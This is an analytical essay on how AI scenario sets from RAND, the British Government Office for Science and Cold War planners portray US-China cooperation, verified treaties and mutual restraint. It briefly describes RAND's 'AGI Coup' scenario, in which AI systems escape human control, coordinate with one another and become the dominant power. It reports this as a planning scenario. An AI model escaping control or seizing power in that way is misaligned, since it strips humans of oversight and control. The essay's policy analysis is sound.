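# How national-security scenarios of advanced AI represent cooperation and mutual restraint

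## What a scenario set is and what counts as a cooperative future

A scenario set is a group of contrasting imagined futures, called branches, that an organization publishes together so that planners can test a policy against all of them. Military and civilian planners used such sets during the Cold War, and governments and think tanks began publishing them about advanced AI in the 2020s. Many of the newer sets focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, and on what the United States and China do as it approaches. In some possible futures, the two rivals work together or practice mutual restraint, with each limiting its own AI on condition that the other does too. Officials can prepare for those futures only if someone has written them down.

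Scenarios differ from forecasts by allowing the way a system works to change. Most forecasting models project historical trends forward and rest on a fixed view of the system, according to *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a handbook for British officials from the Government Office for Science. An analyst can vary an assumption such as economic growth to get high, medium and low results, but the underlying view stays the same, and the world departs further from it over longer periods. Scenario writers also often decline to attach probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) leaves likelihoods out of its scope. Pavel, Ke and colleagues put impact ahead of probability when choosing futures for *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a report from the American research organization RAND. During the Cold War, the Hudson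 Institute, an American think tank, similarly asked readers to treat its outline of trends as a "heuristic device" for bringing out disagreements.

A scenario set can fail by leaving out the one future that would have exposed a weakness in the plan, whereas a forecast fails when the predicted event does not happen. Suppose a defense ministry intends to buy computing power for an open-ended race with a rival. If a treaty capped the largest AI training runs, the ministry would need inspectors, monitoring equipment and legal authority to open its own data centers to foreigners, and some of its new hardware might stand idle. Officials would discover this only by testing the plan against a scenario with such a treaty. That scenario can be worth including even if it is unlikely, but room is limited, since a set that busy people will read holds perhaps four to eight futures.

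### How branches arise and how they disappear

The most common way to build a scenario set is the two-by-two matrix. In the version that the Government Office for Science teaches, a workshop starts with at least ten factors that are both important and highly uncertain. The participants turn each factor into a line between two opposite outcomes, then choose two independent lines as the axes. The axes cross to form four quadrants, and the group describes the world in each one, then names it.

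A small example for AI might take the pace of technical progress as one axis and relations between the United States and China as the other:

| | AI progress slows | AI progress speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries compete | Long rivalry over modest systems | Race to AGI |
| The two countries cooperate | Common rules for ordinary products | Joint limits on the strongest systems |

Half of these branches are cooperative, and the writers did not have to believe in cooperation to get them. The grid produced them.

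If the second axis is instead whether one developer leads or many share the lead, the grid still has four branches. All four may be worth reading, but none requires the rivals to cooperate. A writer can still add a treaty to one of the stories, but the design doesn't call for it, and a reader who sees four filled quadrants may assume the set is complete. *2x2 Uncertainty*, a page on the futures wiki Libarynth, observes that the technique tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present. If the present is a rivalry, axes drawn from today's worries will mostly produce scenarios with more intense rivalry.

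Writers can also include cooperation as an axis and then eliminate cooperative futures at the next step, when they remove combinations they judge implausible or incoherent. This step matters most in sets with more than two axes. Five axes with two ends each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and if cooperation is one of the axes, 16 of the 32 are cooperative. Suppose the writers decide that rivals would never cooperate while progress is fast. That judgment fixes two axes and leaves three free, so it removes 2³ = 8 combinations, all cooperative. If the writers also decide that rivals would never cooperate while a few firms control the technology, they remove four more. Together, the two judgments cut the cooperative futures from 16 to 4 and leave all 16 competitive ones. The judgments may be right, but they are claims about international politics and need supporting arguments, which a published set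 may or may not supply.

Usually too many scenarios still remain to publish, so someone has to choose among them. For the British AI set, experts voted to cut a shortlist of 13 to five. The Government Office for Science acknowledges in its handbook that picking branches that are different and interesting enough is as much art as science. A panel may drop a future in which a treaty holds and little goes wrong because it lacks drama, or keep it because it adds variety.

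Another convention, the policy-off rule, leaves out new action by the government that will use the scenarios, so that officials can add their own policies and see what changes. The rule makes sense for stress-testing and doesn't delete any branch outright, but it means that a cooperative future has to come about without any new push from that government. This matters a great deal if the government would have to sign the agreement, and little if it is a bystander.

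### Four forms of cooperation

"Cooperation" covers arrangements that require very different things of a state. One is verified arms control, an agreed limit on AI that each side can check the other is observing. The parties need to limit something they can count or see, such as the number of advanced chips in a data center or the use of AI in a class of weapon, and they need a way to check it, such as inspectors, satellites or shared records. Checking matters because a state may defect, which means breaking the agreement, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage. A state can accept the risk of signing if it expects to catch cheating early, but it has good reason to refuse if it would learn of the cheating only after losing the race.

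In joint development, rival states build advanced AI together. If the project works, neither gains a lead, because both own the result. They still have to agree on who controls the finished system and how much each side must reveal about its own methods. Each also needs to know whether the other is running a second project at home.

A mutual pause is an agreement that binds rivals alike to stop or delay developing more capable AI. A scenario branch in which war, sabotage or a technical dead end halts development involves no cooperation, because the rivals did not agree to stop. A pause also differs from a limit on use, which would let laboratories keep building stronger systems as long as armies did not field them.

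Shared safety standards are common rules for testing, building or using AI. They restrict rivals the least, since each may still try to win. In Augmented Growth, one branch of the British set, international standards keep AI systems mostly secure while progress and commerce continue. This future is cooperative, but only to a limited degree, and a defense planner would learn little from it about life under a treaty. These forms of cooperation can also be combined. A pause may or may not include inspections, and a joint project would probably need a ban on separate projects.

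Each form of cooperation can be limited to allies or include rivals. Allied cooperation is often directed against a rival. Democracies may, for example, pool chips, data and talent to stay ahead of China. Rival-inclusive cooperation brings in the main competitor, which in most AI scenario sets means the United States and China cooperate. The two are easy to confuse because both can be described in terms of coalitions, partnership and shared governance. Pavel and colleagues, for instance, have a branch called "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", which they class among the futures that empower the United States. The coalition's members cooperate with each other, but the branch is of little use for testing a plan against mutual restraint because the rival has accepted no obligation. Listing the states whose conduct an agreement binds shows which kind of cooperation it represents.

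A future can be calm without being cooperative. Rivals may leave each other alone because they are busy with domestic problems or because AI has fallen short of their expectations.

### What to ask of each set

Readers can compare scenario sets of different lengths and formats by asking six questions. The first is whether the set has a cooperative branch. If it does, the remaining questions are who takes part, what brings the cooperation about (a disaster, a change of leaders, fear of losing control of the technology, or no stated cause), whether the parties verify the agreement, how the story ends, and what the writers call the branch.

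If a treaty appears in a scenario only to collapse soon after, officials practise surviving a broken treaty but not running one that works. Labels also influence readers. Calling a branch optimistic suggests that it is pleasant but improbable. Calling it implausible excludes it from consideration, and calling it exploitable presents restraint as an opportunity for the side that cheats. Any of these judgments could be correct, but applying the label doesn't prove it. The Government Office for Science warns workshop leaders against giving a positive name to the scenario they prefer and a negative one to the scenario they dislike.

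Defense-oriented bodies are defense and intelligence ministries, military colleges, and research organizations whose mission is national or allied security. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which produced the work by Pavel and colleagues, is one of these organizations. It studies how powerful dual-use technologies alter global competition and threats, and develops policies meant to make the United States, its allies, and the wider world safer. This kind of mission makes national advantage a natural criterion for sorting futures, though it is compatible with an interest in arms control, which is itself a security policy.

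Government-wide and civilian sets are therefore useful for comparison. The British AI scenarios serve every department, from employment to defense, and include global cooperation as an axis. If such sets keep cooperative branches that security sets omit, the cause is more likely to be the security mission, or what its customers expect, than the scenario method. Civilian writers who have worked out a halt or a deal in detail also show what the missing branch could contain. Because so few sets exist, the comparison can offer only suggestive evidence of a cause.

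### Cold War precedents

Writers close to the American defense establishment included cooperative worlds in their scenarios when the rival was the Soviet Union. The best-known case is Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967), which Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, ranks among the most famous and respected products of professional futurism. Kahn had spent about a dozen years at RAND before becoming director of the Hudson Institute, according to his host at the lecture *The Year 2000*. Kahn and Wiener's article in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), which uses the same scheme as the book, starts from a "Standard World" that continues existing trends without great surprises, then describes eight variations. Two are "more integrated" worlds, relatively peaceful and prosperous, with arms control and political coordination among all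 or almost all of the powers, including the superpower rival. One of these aims at stability, the other at economic development. Three more variations are "inward-looking", almost as peaceful but with little arms control, and the last three are in "greater disarray". Looking past 2000, Kahn and Wiener expected the industrial and postindustrial countries to have largely achieved arms control and a moderately stable security arrangement, though probably no world government. However, their definition of an integrated world is only one sentence long and doesn't explain how the powers would check one another.

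*The Long-Range Future of the Navy* (Carenza, McEachen and colleagues, 1971), a group project at the US Naval War College that drew on Kahn and Wiener, goes further. It describes a world of general withdrawal, a cooperative world and a world full of conflict. Each has its own chapter, which covers the state of the world, the position of the United States and then the consequences for the Navy. The group was wary of the Soviet Union, warning in the opening chapter that it might exploit American weakness in 1973 or 1974.

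Its Cooperative World nevertheless answers most of the six questions. The United States and the Soviet Union conclude the first nuclear agreement, probably a limit on the size and number of delivery vehicles, and the other nuclear powers join later. They agree under several pressures, including pollution that crosses borders, dependence on trade, technical projects too large for one country, and weapons so destructive that war stops being a rational choice. The scenario also includes joint development in space and on the deep seabed, where an international regime under the United Nations takes charge. Cooperation grows slowly out of technical agencies whose specialists can agree where statesmen would fail. The agreement lasts, although the parties keep improving their weapons within its limits. The group rejects total nuclear disarmament as impossible while states have competing interests.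 The scenario is weakest on verification, because the passage on the agreement sets out no inspection scheme.

Thirteen months after the study appeared, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles and an interim agreement on offensive ones. The officers could extrapolate from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which were already under way, an advantage that writers on AI may lack. But the officers still had to decide that a limited agreement with an adversary they distrusted was worth a full chapter of naval planning.

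## RAND's eight futures and the treaty that both sides break

In July 2025, half a century after the Navy study, Barry Pavel and colleagues at RAND published eight scenarios for a future with AGI. In one, the United States and China sign an arms control treaty and then both cheat on it. None of the other seven contains an agreement between the two countries. RAND paid for the work out of donations and its own income, so no government department commissioned it. Pavel directed RAND's National Security Research Division at the time, and the report is meant to help policymakers prepare the United States and its allies for AGI.

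### How Pavel and colleagues built the set

The team assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world, and asked who would hold power afterward. They first searched for academic work, using terms such as "geopolitics and AI". They thought the field badly lacked theory, so they added statements from companies, journalists and technologists. Then they drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews of about an hour each, and revised them. The interviewees were AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers, and RAND promised them confidentiality.

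Pavel and colleagues favor impact over probability because, they argue, even a small chance of a massively negative outcome can call for preparation. This is a good reason to include a war or a machine takeover, but a weaker reason to include a treaty that works, which would also change the world without being a disaster. The same rule could have favored such a treaty if they had also counted large benefits, or large demands on the government, as impact.

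The other influence on the design was assumption-based planning, a method that RAND developed for the US Army around 1990. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes it as a way to make existing plans sturdier. Planners list the assumptions on which a plan rests, then identify those that could fail within the planning period and would force significant changes to the plan if they did. Next they define signposts, events that clearly show an assumption weakening. Finally they choose shaping actions, which try to prevent or bring about an assumption's failure, and hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case it happens. Dewar and colleagues recommend looking for good hedging actions by describing a fictitious but plausible world in which the assumption has already failed.

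That world can be friendlier than the present. One example comes from Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering building a very expensive platform for the Troll gas field. The investment assumed that gas prices would stay high. Prices could collapse if relations between NATO and the Soviet Union improved, because European countries might then drop an informal limit of 35 percent on the Soviet share of their oil and gas markets. Shell's planners therefore wrote a scenario called "The Greening of Russia", in which the Soviet Union restructured itself and opened up to the West. Their list of people who might lead such a change included Mikhail Gorbachev. An Army workshop that used the method explored a world in which the United Nations had replaced the Army as the main international peacekeeper.

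An American strategist could apply the method to AI in the same way. If a plan for an open-ended race assumes that China will never accept a limit, or never keep one, the method calls for imagining a world in which China accepts a limit and keeps it. Pavel and colleagues used the method more loosely. They had no existing plan to test, and they mainly set out the key assumptions beneath each scenario. Their procedure did not require them to reverse the assumption that China would act in bad faith.

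### The grid

The eight scenarios come from crossing two axes. The first is how centralized AGI development is, ranging from a single developer or a small coalition to many developers. Interviewees regularly called this important, and Pavel and colleagues liked it partly because American policy, such as export controls on chips, can influence it. The second is the change in geopolitical power that follows, which has four possible outcomes.

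| Outcome | Several actors race (decentralized) | One actor leads (centralized) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI empowers the United States | **Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads**: the United States and its allies adopt AGI quickly and keep its inputs from their rivals | **The New '90s**: American companies, working closely with their government, reach AGI more than a year before anyone else |
| AGI empowers US adversaries | **Cold War 2**: the United States and China build roughly equal AGI, and the United States loses its clear edge | **Authoritarian Advantage**: AGI suits centralized rule, and China gains influence while unrest and job losses weaken the United States |
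| AGI disempowers both | **The Wild Frontier**: AGI spreads to companies, criminals and political radicals, and states struggle to cope | **The AGI Coup**: AI systems escape human control, work together and become the dominant power |
| AGI development halts | **The Corked Bottle**: an accident leads to a treaty, which the United States and China both evade | **Mushroom Cloud Computing**: China fears falling behind for good and turns toward war |

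The second axis here is a consequence, whereas both axes in the textbook matrix are causes. Each scenario starts with who gains power, and the authors then have to explain how the world got there. Relations between the United States and China could have been a causal axis, as in the small example grid in the previous section, and half the cells would then have been cooperative. Instead, the "appetite and incentive for global governance" is one of the secondary variables, which the authors bring into a story when they consider them especially important. They also acknowledge that the axes aren't fully independent, since geopolitical decisions can affect how centralized development becomes.

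The wording of the grid narrows the possibilities further. The text defines decentralized development only as several actors building AGI, but the grid labels the same row "Multiple actors tightly race to develop AGI". That label excludes a world in which several countries build AGI at an agreed pace, with inspectors in one another's data centers, even though such a world fits the text's definition.

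### The Corked Bottle

The scenario begins with an AI accident, such as a large-scale malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. Alarmed governments agree on a treaty that requires nations to restrict AGI development and to let international monitors into their data centers. Pavel and colleagues compare it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The leading AI nations, including the United States and China, sign the treaty.

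Both countries then skirt the requirements. The treaty slows them down significantly, but they keep funding powerful AI because the advantage could be so large. Monitoring is patchy, so each side suspects the other of secret work and looks for indirect evidence, such as a burst of scientific breakthroughs or an unusual change in economic growth or construction. Each also worries that its own systems are unreliable. Their militaries explore uses for AGI but have trouble establishing that it is safe enough to field. The scenario ends with the treaty still in place and the situation highly unstable. Either power might openly break out of the treaty and pursue military dominance, or deploy systems just short of AGI in peacetime operations.

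The authors assume that the treaty's restrictions in this story are fairly effective at keeping AGI away from nonstate actors, and that the early warning allows the world to avoid the chaos of The Wild Frontier. They can assume this because AGI remains expensive in the story, so only a few actors could build it anyway. However, they expect a prisoner's dilemma between the two main rivals, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither cheated than if both did.

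The vignette assumes that both sides cheat. The United States and China sign the treaty and evade it in adjoining sentences, with no change of leadership, failed inspection, or discovery of the other's violation to provoke them. The commentary attributes the cheating to mistrust, the fear of falling behind, and the difficulty of monitoring a complex and opaque technology. These are serious reasons, but the paper also states that the treaty's effectiveness depends on the parties' willingness to comply and on how robust the monitoring is. Both compliance and monitoring could turn out well or badly, and the eight futures cover only the bad result.

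RAND does reverse an assumption elsewhere. Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads depends on developers being able to make AGI reliable, which the commentary calls a significant and disputed assumption. The AGI Coup later examines the opposite. The Corked Bottle has no companion scenario in which monitoring is good. Such a scenario would let officials ask how intrusive the inspections had to be, what the United States had to reveal, and whether the treaty survived the next technical advance.

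The historical comparisons are less discouraging than the story. Besides the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Pavel and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a case of two powers controlling weapons while they continued to develop others. The 1987 treaty also abolished a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of violating it. A scenario modeled on the full history would have included years of observed restraint before a violation and collapse.

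The Corked Bottle's position in the grid is also odd. The authors define a halt as AGI development stopping before AGI arrives, with no effect on geopolitics, and they describe the halted futures as ones in which no actor brings the technology to maturity. Yet in The Corked Bottle the two strongest powers are still working toward AGI, and nations cautiously deploy the technology while they watch each other, so the cell holds a slower and partly hidden race. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a newsletter item announcing the report, describes The Corked Bottle as a future in which the world halts AGI development after a large-scale malfunction, but doesn't mention the evasion.

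### A halt through war and cooperation against a rival

The other halted future, Mushroom Cloud Computing, involves no agreement. China sees the growing American lead in AI as a military threat, and American restrictions on advanced chips increasingly strain its economy. Its leaders come to fear falling behind permanently and losing control at home. Pavel and colleagues compare their position to Japan's before the attack on Pearl Harbor. China might then step up its efforts to control Taiwan, which produces many of the world's advanced chips, and threaten to take the island by force.

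The vignette stops on the brink of a conflict that "could spiral out of control" and never describes AI development ending. Readers must infer the halt from the scenario's place in the grid, where the word "War" follows the title, and from the commentary, where the authors assume that controlling key points in the supply chain is enough to hold back a rival's program. The authors also note that China has reasons for caution that Japan lacked in 1941, including its nuclear weapons and its close ties to the world economy. The scenario is a useful warning about how export controls could contribute to a war.

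A leading country could also stop by choice. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a future US-led project prepare detailed crisis plans, like those the United States kept for nuclear war. One plan covers pausing the training of the project's most advanced systems because a catastrophe seems imminent. The United States would tell China about the pause, ideally give it verifiable evidence of the dangerous capabilities, and start work on a non-proliferation treaty. Another plan covers a nuclear-armed adversary that threatens to attack because the project is close to a decisive advantage. Both situations belong in the same cell of the RAND grid, where one actor leads and development is in danger of stopping, but Pavel and colleagues wrote only one scenario per cell and chose the war for this one.

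Most of the cooperation in the set takes place in the scenario "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads." Companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI, and defensive military uses keep pace with offensive ones, so the technology doesn't upset the military balance. American and European regulators agree on a common approach that speeds up deployment in both markets. The United States, Europe and other allies also restrict access to chips, data and other inputs. China and Russia struggle to exploit their own breakthroughs and fall further behind. The scenario requires a great deal of diplomacy, all of it among allies, because the United States doesn't control the chip supply chain alone and needs partners such as Japan and South Korea to enforce export controls.

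In the concluding chapter, Pavel and colleagues blur the distinction by citing this scenario as evidence that successful governance depends on trust between major powers, a shared view of the threats, and institutions that can monitor compliance. In the scenario, the United States and China have neither that trust nor those institutions, so the description fits only if the major powers are America's allies.

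*The Hopium Wars* disputes that this general strategy serves American interests at all. It criticizes the idea of an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies seeks a clear lead in powerful AI, and argues that if the United States races China to AGI, "the only winners will be machines". The dispute depends largely on whether the leading side could control the AI it had built, which would make its lead worth having. Without that control, the coalition would be hurrying toward the outcome in The AGI Coup, and mutual restraint would be in both rivals' interest. Pavel and colleagues admit that their favorable scenario depends on whether the AI can be controlled, but in none of their scenarios do the rivals recognize their shared interest in restraint and stick to it.

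The commentary on Cold War 2 comes closer to describing cooperation between rivals. The authors suggest that, in that future, greater openness about AGI development could reduce misperception, and unofficial talks between experts from both countries could build trust and identify areas for limited cooperation. But this is advice for managing a rivalry, and neither measure appears in the story.

### Where a joint project would fit

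The outcome axis measures which side has gained power relative to the other. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out a fifth outcome, in which AGI strengthens the United States and its adversaries proportionally, compared with the rest of the world. They explain that such gains often tend to favor one side, and say they have considered this outcome "to varying degrees" within the first two.

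A simple calculation shows how much this decision matters. Suppose the United States begins with 10 units of power, China with 8 and everyone else with 12, for a total of 30. A joint AGI project doubles the power of the two partners and leaves everyone else's unchanged, so the total rises to 48. The ratio between the two countries is still 10 to 8, but the American share of the total rises from 33 to 42 percent and the Chinese share from 27 to 33 percent. The United States has gained relative to the world, which is the definition of the first outcome, and China has gained relative to its earlier position, which is most of the definition of the second.

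If the partners share the benefits of AGI with everyone and all three numbers double, the whole world is richer but every share stays the same. This future meets none of the four definitions, because nobody has gained or lost relative power and development hasn't halted. The grid therefore has no cell for an outcome that may be what advocates of a global project want most.

A third version gives both countries equal control of AGI, which brings China level with the United States and so worsens the American relative position. RAND places Cold War 2 under "AGI empowers US adversaries" because AI has leveled the two powers, even though neither has won. A peaceful joint project with equal access would go in the same column. The fairer such a deal was to China, the more it would count as an American loss, even if it had prevented a war or an accident that would have left both countries worse off.

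Security planners have reason to measure relative advantage, because a rival can use it to coerce, and two countries that both grow richer may still end up at war. The gains from cooperation are rarely equal, but an uneven agreement can still be better for both sides than a race. Officials deciding whether to sign would want to compare those two outcomes. An axis that recorded whether each side was better off than without an agreement would have made that comparison possible.

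A joint project doesn't fit the other axis well either. RAND counts development by a small coalition as centralized, and mentions that countries willing to share research could form one, but it says its centralized scenarios generally assume clear dominance by a single actor. If the United States ran the project, the nearest match would be The New '90s, which describes an American lead. If China gained more from the project, the nearest match would be Authoritarian Advantage, which describes Chinese dominance. If an international agency controlled the AGI and both governments lost power to it, the project would belong beside The AGI Coup, which describes a machine takeover.

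Current proposals are similarly hard to place in the RAND grid. Hours before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in May 2026, an OpenAI executive said the company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). This might count as empowering the United States, because Americans would lead the body. China's membership, which makes the proposal rival-inclusive, would not affect the classification. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" outside the two superpowers, citing the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. If the partnership succeeded, the United States and China might both lose relative power. It would then fall under the outcome that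 disempowers both, alongside the chaos of The Wild Frontier.

Less than two years earlier, RAND had used a scheme that left more room for cooperation. *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) described four near-term futures that differ in who controls AI development. American companies lead in one, the US government takes over in another, and Chinese organizations surprise the world in a third. In the fourth, the "Great Power Public-Private Consortium", many governments fund a body that shares computing resources and develops ways to check that AI systems are trustworthy. International bodies set standards for responsible use, and the result is a healthy AI sector and economic growth. A consortium fits more easily into this scheme than into one based on who gains power over whom.

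It is unclear whether the fourth future includes a deal with China. Its name refers to great powers and its partnerships stretch across the world, but the text never lists China as a member, and the photograph shows leaders at a G7 summit. The text also says little about how rivals would settle a dispute. Still, this future is cooperative and ends well, and the 2025 report has no counterpart to it, although four of the 2023 authors worked on both.

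### What the interviewees saw

The interviews used an earlier set of scenarios than the final eight. Pavel and colleagues refer to four initial scenarios, and the interview protocol also refers to four outcomes but lists five. One may have been added late, but the report doesn't explain the discrepancy. The protocol divides the outcomes into those in which governance wins and those in which it loses. The report doesn't trace each outcome to the final eight scenarios, so the matches in the last column below are based on the descriptions.

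| Outcome in the interviews | Heading in the protocol | Closest match in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| New Renaissance: AGI development proceeds under controls, and science flourishes | Governance Wins | None |
| The Corked Bottle: development halts because the risks seem too great | Governance Wins | The Corked Bottle, with evasion by both rivals |
| The New AI-Driven Enlightenment: governance is not feasible, and the role of humans is uncertain | Governance Loses | The AGI Coup |
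| The SuperAGIPower: one country or alliance predominates and leaves others out | Governance Loses | The New '90s, Authoritarian Advantage and Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads |
| Anarchy: nonstate actors harness AGI, and states weaken | Governance Loses | The Wild Frontier |

The two scenarios in which governance succeeded both changed for the worse. New Renaissance disappeared, and The Corked Bottle changed from a simple halt to a treaty that the main parties violate. Cold War 2 and Mushroom Cloud Computing, which have no clear precursor in the interview protocol, are both about rivalry between the United States and China. Interviewees may have suggested them, since the interviewers asked what other futures policymakers should consider.

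The standard of success also changed between the protocol and the final report, from whether humanity had AGI under control to whether the United States had come out ahead. In the protocol, an alliance that dominates AGI while others are left "out in the AGI cold" is a failure of governance. In the final report, a dominant alliance of democracies is the positive outcome from an American point of view, and the report says that it reflects what many policymakers and technologists hope will happen. New Renaissance is hard to place in a grid based on the second standard because the scenario specifies that AGI is under control but not who comes out ahead.

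For the same reason, its removal doesn't prove that the authors rejected a US-China deal. The short description doesn't specify who imposes the controls or whether China accepts them. Some of its content survives in The New '90s, where policymakers find arrangements under American leadership to deploy AGI safely and limit social disruption. Only The Corked Bottle includes controls that rivals accept together, and those controls fail.

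The interviewers asked each expert which outcome they thought most likely and which they preferred. The published appendix summarizes themes in the answers but gives no counts. The experts disagreed about cooperation. Some favored a "CERN for AI", which would concentrate AGI development in one multilateral body. Others doubted that it could succeed and wanted the United States to keep a permanent lead together with trusted partners.

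People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for several different institutions, so support for it doesn't necessarily mean support for working with China. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, uses it for an international project that would train the most advanced models in a single facility. A separate agency would monitor compliance, and only countries that verifiably committed to safe practices could accumulate large amounts of computing power. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, uses the same phrase for an institution that would give Europe trustworthy AI of its own. Supporters of an international AGI project also disagree about China's place in it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively prefers a coalition of democracies to a project led by the United Nations, because the coalition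 would be more feasible and would make fewer concessions to authoritarian countries. But it would also be less likely to include China, and leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

The experts whom Pavel and colleagues interviewed were skeptical of global governance in general, mainly because national interests conflict and the technology moves fast. They expected cooperative approaches to fail if the United States and China distrusted each other. Several nevertheless proposed a partnership between governments and AI developers that might include participants from rival countries, while others thought a smaller group of allies would bring the United States more of the benefits. This skepticism is evidence against giving a working treaty a high probability, but it is a weaker reason to omit one, because Pavel and colleagues had already decided to choose futures for their impact.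 The interviewees' main doubt also depended on distrust, which a scenario could have varied.

The skepticism may also come partly from how little detail the proposals contain. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage argues that the biggest obstacle to a CERN for AI is the lack of a detailed plan that answers concerns about feasibility and fits the incentives of companies and countries, and that people will naturally be skeptical without one. Scenario writers can supply some of that detail, since they have to say who joins, what each side gives up and what happens when someone cheats. If they leave out cooperation because nobody has worked out the details, the proposals will stay vague, and the next group of interviewees will have the same reasons to doubt them.

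### The authors' defense

Pavel and colleagues set out to illustrate extreme outcomes and do not claim to cover all possible futures. Their eight scenarios are the subset that interviewees paid most attention to and considered most impactful. They acknowledge that because they interviewed mainly AI experts, technical concerns may have crowded out other factors, and any blind spots the experts had may carry over into the scenarios. They describe the two halted futures as an incomplete sample, included to remind policymakers that development could stop.

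This answers any charge that they misrepresented the set as complete. They never promised a working treaty, and their space was limited. Their reliance on AI experts could also be an innocent reason for the gap, since people who had negotiated or inspected arms agreements might have had more to say about what makes a treaty last. But none of this explains why, with room for one agreement between the rivals, they chose one with patchy monitoring and two cheating signatories over a better one. Near its start, the report quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on the "tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable", and a verified limit on AI is unfamiliar in this sense.

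RAND itself has not dismissed the idea. A month after the report appeared, another RAND newsletter item, *Reducing AI Risks* (2025), introduced a paper by RAND researchers on how the United States and China could avoid an unwanted war over AGI. The researchers expect that some cooperation would probably help both countries avoid bad outcomes, and they want work on its foundations to begin right away. They also warn that this will take a deliberate, carefully calibrated diplomatic effort.

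The eight scenarios give officials little help in preparing for that effort. Pavel and colleagues draw three broad implications for policymakers: invest in American leadership in AI, build strong alliances around shared principles for governing AGI, and develop robust safety protocols. They present the first as useful across several favorable scenarios and the second as crucial where American interests are protected. They do not list negotiating with China or building the capacity to inspect its data centers.

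## The British government's AI 2030 scenarios

Britain's Government Office for Science made cooperation between countries one of the axes of its scenarios, whereas the RAND team treated the appetite for global governance as a secondary variable. The office also gave every branch a cooperation score from 1 to 5, so readers can measure how much cooperation its scenarios contain.

The Government Office for Science has published two sets of scenarios. It made the first, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), quickly in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. The report is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025. Its replacement, the similarly titled *AI Scenarios 2030*, followed in June 2026. No branch in the first set scores above 3 for cooperation. One branch in the second set scores 5, but the office had redefined that score.

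The Ministry of Defence contributed to both sets of scenarios. The twenty public bodies that contributed to the first also included the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Twelve other departments and agencies, most of them civilian, took part in the second.

### From 32 combinations to five

The first set of scenarios drew on more than 70 experts. It groups 27 uncertain factors into five axes: how capable AI becomes, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. The cooperation axis ranges from countries sharing resources and aligning their regulations, with less conflict and supply-chain disruption, to countries withholding resources and adopting divergent regulations, with more conflict and disruption.

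The five axes give 32 combinations, 16 of them cooperative. The team used morphological analysis, a method for working out how several variables can plausibly combine. They tested each end of each axis against the ends of the others and discarded combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on these, and the office settled on five that it considered diverse and interesting enough.

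The Government Office for Science doesn't list the 19 combinations that failed the coherence test or the eight that were rejected in the vote, so readers can't tell how many of the 16 cooperative combinations reached the shortlist or why the others failed. The closest it comes to an explanation is a series of tables showing which outcomes experts judged to fit together best.

| Outcome | Outcomes that experts found most coherent with it |
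|---|---|
| Higher capability | Controlled access, less safe systems, lower cooperation |
| Lower capability | Open access, less safe systems |
| Controlled access | Higher capability, higher use, higher cooperation |
| Open access | Lower capability, less safe systems |
| Safer systems | Higher use, higher cooperation |
| Less safe systems | Open access, higher capability |
| Higher use | Controlled access, safer systems, higher cooperation |
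| Lower use | Open access, less safe systems |
| Higher cooperation | Controlled access, safer systems, higher use |
| Lower cooperation | Less safe systems, higher capability |

The British government's AI 2030 scenarios present cooperation mostly favourably. The experts thought that countries could agree on rules more easily if a few companies controlled access to AI, and that global agreement would make systems safer and build the public trust needed for wide use. High AI capability was the only factor that counted against cooperation.

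A simple count shows how well a cooperative future with advanced AI fits these judgments. Once duplicates are gone, the table contains 14 different pairs of outcomes. A complete future takes one outcome from each of the five axes, and none of the 32 combinations contains more than six of the 14 pairs. Three combinations reach six:

- advanced AI, controlled access, safe systems, high use and high cooperation;
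- advanced AI, open access, unsafe systems, low use and low cooperation;
- weaker AI, open access, unsafe systems, low use and low cooperation.

The second of these corresponds to a published scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI. The cooperative combination isn't among the five final scenarios. The closest to it is Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, which has very capable AI, tightly controlled access, fairly safe systems and wide use, but a cooperation score of only 2. That scenario contains four of the 14 pairs. Changing only its cooperation level, from low to high, would raise the count to six.

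The count is crude. It weighs every pair equally, the office offered the pairs only as key examples, and the team was looking for contradictions, which the tables don't record. The experts may have thought advanced AI and high cooperation so incompatible that nothing else mattered. But the only reason given in the tables is that it is "plausible" that highly capable systems could drive an arms race. That supports including an arms race among the scenarios, but doesn't show that combining advanced AI with high cooperation would be incoherent.

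### The five futures of the first set

| Scenario | Capability | Cooperation | Relations between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | Open-source breakthroughs give states new cyber and military tools, and incidents lead to conflicts between blocs |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | States race one another. Western countries make more of their own chips, so the blocs depend on each other less and the risk of conflict rises |
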